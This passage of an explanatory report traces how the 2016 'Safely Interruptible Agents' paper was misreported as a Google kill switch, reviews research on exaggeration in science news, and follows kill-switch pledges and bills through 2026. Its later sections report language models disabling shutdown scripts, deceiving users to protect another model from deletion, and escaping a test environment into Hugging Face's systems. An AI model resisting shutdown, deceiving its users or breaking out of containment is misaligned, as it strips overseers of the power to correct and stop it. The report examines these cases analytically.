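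The result goes a little further than the 2016 proofs, which cover Q-learning only when its estimates are stored in a table. But it is a single success with a small network in a tiny world, and the researchers warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

Another of their worlds shows a drawback of Rainbow's indifference. The agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 more. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drinks the whisky because its value estimates assume it can still walk straight to the coin afterward. When the researchers gave the same agent Sarsa's update rule, it learned to avoid the flask.

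## Where the kill-switch reading came from and what researchers learned

Researchers who corrected the press in 2016 and 2017 said little about how the mistake had arisen. The possible causes are the paper's own wording, the authors' interviews, Google's name, science fiction and news outlets' habit of copying one another. The stories' dates and errors help distinguish between these causes.

### The wording of the paper

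The button comes from Orseau and Armstrong's own abstract. The first 111 of its 191 words describe an agent that goes wrong, an operator who presses "the big red button" and an agent that learns to disable it. The paper's own contribution comes after that. Ten of the eleven stories compared earlier quote at least part of the sentence about the button.

Gizmodo Australia presented the button as an invention, writing that the mathematics describes methods for building "what the paper cheekily calls a 'big red button'" into AI, but in the abstract the operator already has the button. MIRI's notice had a drier phrase, "error-tolerant agent designs", which none of the eleven headlines used.

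Orseau and Armstrong wrote the abstract for a machine learning conference, whose attendees were unlikely to mistake the button for the paper's result. The abstract leaves out three conditions that other readers needed to know: the reward function is assumed to be correct, the guarantee applies in the limit of endless learning, and some button presses must fail along the way.

The word "safely" probably caused a different error. In everyday English, a safely interruptible machine is one that people can stop without causing harm, or at least one that reliably stops. The formal definition guarantees neither, because it concerns only what the agent learns in the long run. This may explain why Motherboard, which understood the method, still thought that such an AI could always be shut down. But "safely" appears in none of the eleven headlines, so it does little to explain the kill-switch reading.

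The paper's conclusion is also worded more strongly than its definition. It describes "making sure the agent will not learn to prevent or induce these interruptions", without mentioning the long run. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its announcement that the method "ensures" this. It also extended the result for the ideal agent to "any computable environment", although the theorem covers only deterministic ones. A reporter checking the word "always" against either text would have found little to contradict it.

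### Interviews, Google, films and copying

The interviews came too late to cause the main misreading. Business Insider published its headline before it had reached either author, and at least six of the eleven stories had appeared before Orseau spoke to the BBC on 8 June. His phrases do explain some of the embellishments. "Make it believe" may be the source of the idea that somebody has to trick the machine, and "frustrated" made the robot sound to Washington Post readers as if it had feelings.

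Google's name appears to have had more influence. Most of the headlines name Google or DeepMind and leave out Oxford. The name may also have encouraged reporters to use the verbs "developed" and "building", since people expect companies, more than universities, to make products. But the exaggeration didn't depend on Google, since EPFL's publicity in 2017 was also exaggerated.

The kill-switch story drew on science fiction for a plot that the 2016 paper lacked. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, points out that stories about AI long predate the technology, and that both developers and critics describe AI systems in magical or superhuman language. Journalists had already used Terminator pictures for the 2015 open letter, which had nothing to do with a shutdown button. The 2016 paper's example of a robot that stays indoors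 to avoid the rain is less dramatic than a machine that turns on its makers, which gives people an obvious reason to want a switch.

Copying is the best documented cause of the misreading, because the sites credited one another. Copying can't explain how the misreading began, but as sites copied, they left out details that might have limited it, such as the doubt about other algorithms.

The authors therefore bear some responsibility for the talk of a button, but reporters bear most of the responsibility for the claim that Google had made one. Nothing in the paper required that claim, and Digital Trends described the work better using the same text.

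### Studies of exaggeration in science news

Researchers have studied this division of responsibility most closely in health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with any resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the article in giving advice to readers, making causal claims from correlations, or drawing conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. For example, an article might report that wine drinkers have higher rates of cancer, and the release might announce that wine causes cancer.

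| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news when the release exaggerated | Share of news when it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Non-human research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios make the differences look larger than they are. For causal claims, 81% means odds of about 4.3 to 1, and 18% means odds of about 0.22 to 1. The ratio between them is roughly 20, although the stories were only four and a half times as likely to exaggerate.

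Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since some journal articles might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. They still assign most of the responsibility to the scientists, who usually help draft and approve the releases. They also blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to do more in less time. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) adds that journalists routinely reuse the content of releases, often without enough checking.

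Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern held for causal claims and for research on animals, but not for advice. They thought this might be because their definition of exaggerated advice would include a press officer's sensible warning against eating too much chocolate. They also cite a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so careful wording may reduce coverage in some places.

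Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, went further and altered the releases. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers assigned each one at random to one of four groups:

- In one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a correlation.
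- In another, they inserted a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In a third, they proposed both changes.
- In the control group, they suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices were free to reject the suggestions. The researchers then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each release belonged to.

The randomised comparison showed only a small effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to align the release with it, and 52% when they hadn't. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, which is no clear difference. One reason is that many press offices were already writing carefully, so the releases in the different groups were much alike. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following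 academic study of health news* that causal overstatement in press releases declined after the 2014 study.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by their final content. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. An explicit statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news items when the release included one, and in fewer than 1% otherwise. This comparison was not randomised, so the more careful releases may have differed in other ways. Neither comparison showed that matching the claims to the evidence reduced coverage.

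### How far the findings apply to AI

In June 2016, many reporters quoted the abstract directly, so it served much like a press release. The health studies make it plausible that its wording shaped the news, but they can't show how strongly, because the paper consists of theorems and has none of the correlations, mouse experiments or medical advice those studies examined. The nearest equivalent is the paper's ideal agent, which no computer can run. Tech.co treated it as grounds for optimism about real machines, much as a health reporter might treat a result in mice as a cure for patients.

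Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) compare fields more directly in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. They asked people with relevant degrees to judge about 800 findings from papers alongside the versions in news stories or tweets. In computer science, 43.5% of the reported versions sounded more certain than the original, compared with 29% to 32% in biology, medicine and psychology. Computer science findings were less likely than those in the other fields to become more general, and no more likely to become sensational. But the judges often disagreed. Their agreement on certainty in computer science was only 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher certainty fits the claim that people would "always" stay in charge, but computer science covers much more than AI.

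In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022), Wright, Pei and colleagues used a language model to compare 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news stories. General news outlets strayed further from the papers than science and technology outlets did. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts and overstate those from sections on limitations. The 2016 coverage only partly fits these patterns. ITPro, a technology outlet, turned the authors' doubt about other algorithms into a finding, but many outlets made the abstract sound stronger.

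Both studies are of limited use for the kill-switch story because they examine only sentences that broadly describe the same finding, and measure how the finding changed. They would probably have excluded "Google has developed a big red button" as a failed match because it reports a different finding. The health studies measure whether a claim has grown stronger, so they would also be poorly suited to a story that replaces a result about learning with a piece of hardware.

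*Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), which reports interviews with human-computer interaction researchers, comes closer to what happened in 2016. The researchers described journalists picking out some statements from a press release and ignoring others, even when the release was careful. In one case, a university wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder. It retracted the error, but the claim stayed in international news for days. These recollections can't show how common the problem is. None of these studies measures how news stories about AI safety theorems differ from the papers.

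### Whether the coverage did harm

The coverage can be faulted for telling people that a safeguard existed when it didn't. Readers who believed Google could stop a dangerous AI had less reason to worry about an unsolved problem. The coverage also misrepresented what was difficult. Fitting a switch is easy, so readers who thought the research was about that could reasonably conclude that it was trivial. The Slashdot commenters who recommended a circuit breaker had reasoned correctly from what they had read. Corrections appeared in a forum thread with eleven comments and in the opening paragraph of a conference paper, and they reached far fewer people. Sumner and colleagues warn that everyday misreporting in health news adds up and can erode trust in science, and misreporting could also erode trust in AI safety research.

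One defense of the coverage is that it brought an obscure problem to public attention. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". Within two weeks, general newspapers were explaining why a robot might learn to avoid the people who stop it. Even some joking headlines, such as The Mary Sue's, conveyed the idea. The mistakes also did little harm, because readers could hardly act on them. Nobody in 2016 was relying on Google's button for protection, whereas Adams and colleagues cite research linking news about statins and vaccines to people's health decisions. The EPFL researchers cited the newspaper stories in their own paper and went on to study the problem, so some of the attention may have been useful.

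The disagreement depends largely on what readers remembered, and nobody seems to have asked them. Readers learned something true and fairly unfamiliar if they remembered the warehouse robot, but those who remembered only that Google had a kill switch were left with a false belief. As Adams and colleagues point out, people notice and share headlines most. The false belief therefore probably spread further.

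It is also hard to show that the coverage helped research. Armstrong was talking about machine learning specialists, whom newspapers reach only incidentally, and Orseau, who co-wrote the 2017 gridworld tests, already knew about the problem. The coverage probably misled more people than it informed, but it is hard to identify anyone it harmed at the time. That would change if lawmakers or companies came to treat a working switch as a solution.

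### Lessons that researchers have stated

Neither Orseau nor Armstrong appears to have published a statement on what they learned from the coverage. Apart from the EPFL researchers' correction, most of the advice comes from people writing about AI research in general.

In their 2018 paper "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised "suggestive definitions", in which researchers choose a technical term whose everyday meaning brings in associations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for learning techniques. They thought such names could be useful when properly qualified, and didn't want to ban them. But once a name has caught on, later researchers must either repeat it or confuse readers by replacing it.

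"Safe interruptibility" fits this description, although Lipton and Steinhardt were not writing about it. The EPFL researchers changed the definition but kept the problematic word in their term "dynamic safe interruptibility".

The same dispute arose on LessWrong over a 2019 paper about corrigibility. A researcher objected that the paper called an agent corrigible when it had shown only that the agent met a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. In his own work he wrote "POWER" for the mathematical quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea, and argued separately that the mathematical quantity was a reasonable stand-in for the ordinary idea.

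The 2019 paper's author replied that mathematicians normally use a word in both senses and trust readers to tell them apart. He had listed six properties and proved that his agent met them under stated conditions. He thought using capital letters would depart too far from normal practice and wouldn't stop people from complaining that the definition didn't match their own idea of the word. Still, he had found that researchers used "corrigibility" in many different ways, and he avoided the term as far as possible in later papers. His defence is reasonable for specialists who read the definitions, but a reporter who reads only the title and abstract could easily misunderstand the word.

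Ordinary technical words can cause the same trouble. *Position* (2024), a critique of unscientific claims about human-level AI, notes that terms such as "learning" and "intelligence" have settled meanings among specialists but suggest something larger and more human to other people. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises language technology researchers to explain what such a word means in context or replace it with one that doesn't imply thought.

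Wilson also advises researchers to tolerate some shorthand. When a metaphor comes up in conversation, they can acknowledge that it is natural and then explain what the system does. After saying that the robot "will be frustrated," Orseau could have explained that its estimate for going outside falls below its estimate for sorting boxes. Wilson's paper does not test whether its recommendations improve news coverage.

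### A summary without a button

A reader can draw some further lessons from the episode. A public summary should separate what the researchers assume from what they prove, and its most quotable sentence should contain the result. It should also include the main conditions, because many reporters won't look for them elsewhere. Here is a 60-word summary of "Safely Interruptible Agents" that tries to do this:

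A robot that learns by trial and error may start avoiding situations where people override it. Two researchers have proved that some learning methods eventually lose this bias. The proof assumes that the robot has the correct goals, operates in a simple world and practices forever, and that some overrides fail. Their paper reports no experiments.

| Point | Published abstract | 60-word summary |
|---|---|---|
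| Red button | Mentioned twice | Not mentioned |
| Start of the contribution | After 111 of 191 words | After 17 of 60 words |
| Correct reward function | Not stated | "goals are correct" |
| Guarantee only in the limit | Not stated | "eventually" and "endless" |
| Failed interruptions | Not stated | "some overrides fail" |
| Algorithms | Q-learning and Sarsa | "some learning methods" |
| Ideal agent | Included, and described as uncomputable | Left out |
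| Agents that seek interruption | Included | Left out |

The summary loses some precision by using "simple" for the theorems' conditions on the environment and "goals" for a reward function. It also omits the result about the ideal agent, which many specialists would find the most interesting part, because including it would require explaining why nobody can build such an agent. The summary could accompany the abstract in an announcement but couldn't replace it.

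The title could also be plainer. "Learning despite interruptions" would describe the result without implying that the machine is safe or that someone has invented a way to stop it. It would attract less attention, though, and researchers might reasonably object that it hides the connection with shutdown.

Reporters might still have written about a kill switch, since the phrase was never in the paper. In the health trial, when a press release included an explicit statement about cause and effect, only one news item in five did too. If reporters had treated the assumptions in this summary the same way, about four stories in five would have left them out.

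## "Kill switch" in AI news and law, 2018 to 2026

After 2017, journalists kept using "kill switch" in new stories about AI, and in 2026 two members of the US Congress put the term in the title of a bill. People use it to mean both a way of stopping a system and the idea that the system won't resist being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper was about the system's behavior, while the later pledges and laws are mostly about the owner's means of stopping it.

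### Pledges and laws up to 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. CNBC's headline called this a "kill switch", although the companies had not agreed to build any means of stopping a model and could keep the promise by not developing it.

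California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to the usual meaning of "kill switch". Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Reporters also called this clause a kill switch, and the term was fair because the clause required a means of stopping. It did not address models that interfere with their own shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

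### Reports that language models resisted shutdown

In May 2025, news coverage turned to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported on a test of OpenAI's o3, a large language model. Such models learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, and in this test o3 could also run commands on a computer. The researchers gave it simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In some runs, o3 disabled the shutdown and carried on, despite instructions to allow it.

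In its headline, The Independent announced an "AI revolt" and reported that the model refuses to shut down when instructed. "Refuses" suggests that it does so every time, but o3 interfered in only a small minority of runs when instructed to allow the shutdown. Palisade also kept control of the experiment, because the model had disabled only a mechanism within its reach and the researchers could still have ended the experiment from outside.

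Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then pointed out that o3 had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they specified that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped interfering. They concluded that the interference came from ambiguity about which instruction mattered more, and that the test was weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Palisade repeated its tests with clearer instructions and reported that interference became less common, but that some models, including o3, still interfered.

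Ambiguous instructions therefore probably explain much of the original result, but not all of it if Palisade's later tests are sound. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because a person trying to stop a system in an emergency may not word the instruction carefully. Palisade suggested that rewarding a model for solving problems in training may also reward it for getting round obstacles. That would resemble the incentive in the 2016 paper, although nobody has shown that o3 learned this behaviour from interruptions.

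In April 2026, Fortune published a similar story, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), about a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz. The researchers gave seven language models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven sometimes acted to protect the other model, for example by deceiving the user or disabling the shutdown.

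The article takes the term "kill switch" from an interview that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the year before, in which he said that such a switch would become harder to find and implement. The headline attaches his prediction to the new study, although the experiment did not involve searching for a kill switch or test whether a company could turn its models off. The rest of the headline says that chatbots "will defy orders" if someone asks them to delete another model, which is a stronger claim than a set of experimental scenarios can support.

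The headline only partly conveys how the study bears on shutdown. Companies increasingly use AI agents to supervise other AI agents, and the researchers warned that a supervising model might avoid flagging a failure or recommending a shutdown. A company that relied on one model to help stop another could therefore lose some of its ability to intervene. The 2016 theorems don't cover this case, because they concern an agent's response to its own interruptions.

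Rogelberg also cited a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as evidence that such misbehaviour is "widespread". The think tank examined 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 cases, about four per thousand transcripts, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. The cases show that these problems occur outside laboratories, but "widespread" is a poor description of that rate.

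### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is mainly about how the owner of an AI system can stop it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. This description is based on the text Lieu posted on his website.

The bill covers AI systems if the computing power used to develop them would cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to outside users, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions of covered systems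 and companies every year.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules. These would require each company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' press release, lists throttling (slowing a system or giving it less computing power) beside suspension and shutdown as something developers would have to be able to do. The bill itself only requires the department to consider mandating throttling, as part of a graduated set of responses that also includes disabling one capability, or moving a service to a backup or an older version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt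 critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company that depended on a model might prefer a slower service to none.

The bill would also give the department emergency powers. If the department determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which would let it restart the system later.

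A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

Breaking the ordinary rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, less than even the lower maximum penalty.

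Much of the coverage described these powers accurately. *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an explainer from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, said that the bill would not create a single button in a government building and that the company would carry out any order itself. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) was less exact in reporting that the department could shut down models that the government "deems too dangerous". Under the bill, the department must first determine that an incident has happened, even if it considers a model dangerous.

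### What the bill contains about systems that resist

The definition of a covered incident does deal with resistance. Any of the following would count, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
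- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The sabotage clause does not specify who or what must be responsible, so it could also apply to a rogue employee. Most of these events count even if they cause no harm. For example, a model that disabled its shutdown procedure in ordinary use would count, even if someone stopped it a minute later.

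If an incident occurred, the company would have 15 days after learning of it to send a report, and the department could issue an order. But the bill contains no explicit duty to build systems that don't resist shutdown, or to test whether they do. If a model had successfully interfered with a shutdown, the department's emergency remedy would be to order the company to shut it down, which would help only if the company had another method the model could not affect.

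On a stricter reading, a company whose model can defeat the shutdown procedure arguably lacks the "technical capability" to shut it down, and so would already be breaking the rule. The bill would let the department adopt that reading when it writes the rules, or address resistance to shutdown in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". He gave this as a reason to require kill switches, but it is at least as good a reason to require evidence that a switch works on a system that resists it.

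### The Hugging Face breach and the testing exclusion

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, two days before the bill's introduction, that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported that the lawmakers intended their bill to address such incidents. It also reported that the legislation "specifically references" the breach, but that reference is in the sponsors' statement, and the bill itself names no incident.

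It is uncertain whether the bill would have applied. The breach began during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI prompted its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, and the bill excludes events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised this problem and added that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

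Both points are arguable. The text defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once the models had reached another company's servers. The definition of a covered system mentions only its computing cost, so a company that qualifies through its public products might have the same duties for an unreleased model. A court or the department would have to decide.

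The exclusion is sensible because developers would have a reason to stop testing for shutdown resistance if each positive result counted as an incident. Researchers test for it by setting up situations in which it might occur, as Palisade did with o3. The exclusion also means the experiments behind the 2025 and 2026 headlines would not have triggered the bill's powers.

According to Roll Call, Hugging Face announced the week before the bill was introduced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the agent turned out to be running on OpenAI's models. A shutdown capability might not have helped much there, because it is of little use until somebody notices that the system needs stopping.

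Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) made a broader case against the bill. The magazine, which generally opposes regulation, quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to deal quickly with a cyber intrusion. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. His second point is more persuasive, because a company could pass an inspection by shutting down a model that does nothing to prevent it.

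Reason also reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the timing makes that doubtful. The text Lieu posted is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters could not yet have read about OpenAI's part in the breach. The magazine's headline says the act won't stop rogue AI, but the article only calls it "unclear" whether a mandatory switch would stop the kind of emergency the bill is meant for.

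### The AI Emergency Button Act

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Developers would decide when to use it, whereas Lieu's bill would also let the government order a shutdown.

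On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad rule, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

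The answer to Paul's question about prescriptions depends heavily on definitions. Lieu's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most specialised medical software, but not a hospital tool built on one of the largest models.

Kennedy described a kill switch as "basically an emergency shut-off", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Engineers ordinarily use the term this way, to mean only a way of stopping a system. But Kennedy's worst case was a model that improves itself until people can no longer control it, and an emergency shut-off would be least dependable against such a model.

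The headlines on the vote also exaggerated. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, and The New York Sun both described the bill as dead. An objection to unanimous consent only blocks expedited passage, and the Senate could still take up the bill under regular procedure.

### Nadella's emergency brake and Gates's doubts

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X that companies should treat powerful AI models like employees who might betray them. The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* quotes his advice to "assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". He wanted someone with the proper authority to be able to suspend a model or turn it off at any time, even halfway through a job, and compared this to an emergency brake. NDTV Profit's *Call For Kill Switch*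 (2026) put both "kill switch" and "emergency brake" in its headline, but the article itself uses only "emergency brake", Nadella's own term.

After Paul's objection in the Senate, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that a kill switch would not be enough, and that the public discussion of it showed how little some people knew about the technology. Antena 3's *Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur*, a Romanian report based on Politico's, adds that he did not oppose having one. He thought AI systems could not yet take over computers in a way that nobody could stop. He considered people who use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism the urgent danger, and wanted the law to make companies monitor their advanced models and keep records of what they do.

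Nadella listed the brake among several safeguards, including tamper-proof records and independent audits, so he, like Gates, didn't regard it as sufficient. The main difference is that Gates was worried about a criminal with an obedient model, while Nadella was worried about a model that its owner cannot trust.

Nadella's proposal also comes closer than either bill to combining the two meanings of "kill switch". He wanted controls that were separate from the model, so that they would work whatever the model did. The 2016 paper relied instead on how the agent learns. But separate controls depend on the model finding no way to reach them, and the Hugging Face breach began when models escaped an environment that was supposed to contain them.

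### Links to the 2016 paper and the bills' status

Orseau and Armstrong's paper is not mentioned in H.R. 9917, in the Roll Call and Broadband Breakfast articles about the bill, or in Fortune's story about models that protected other models. There is no evidence that lawmakers took the term "kill switch" from the 2016 headlines. Engineers already used it, so Congress could easily have adopted it without them.

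A shutdown law had some support in both parties in the autumn. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that, at a conference on 8 October, Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, backed a kill-switch requirement and hoped Congress would act after the November elections. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek had already ordered state officials to consider a kill switch for certain AI systems the state buys.

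Neither federal bill had become law by the start of December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and there seem to be no reports of further Senate action on Kennedy's bill. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted his bill passed before the new Congress took office on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses.
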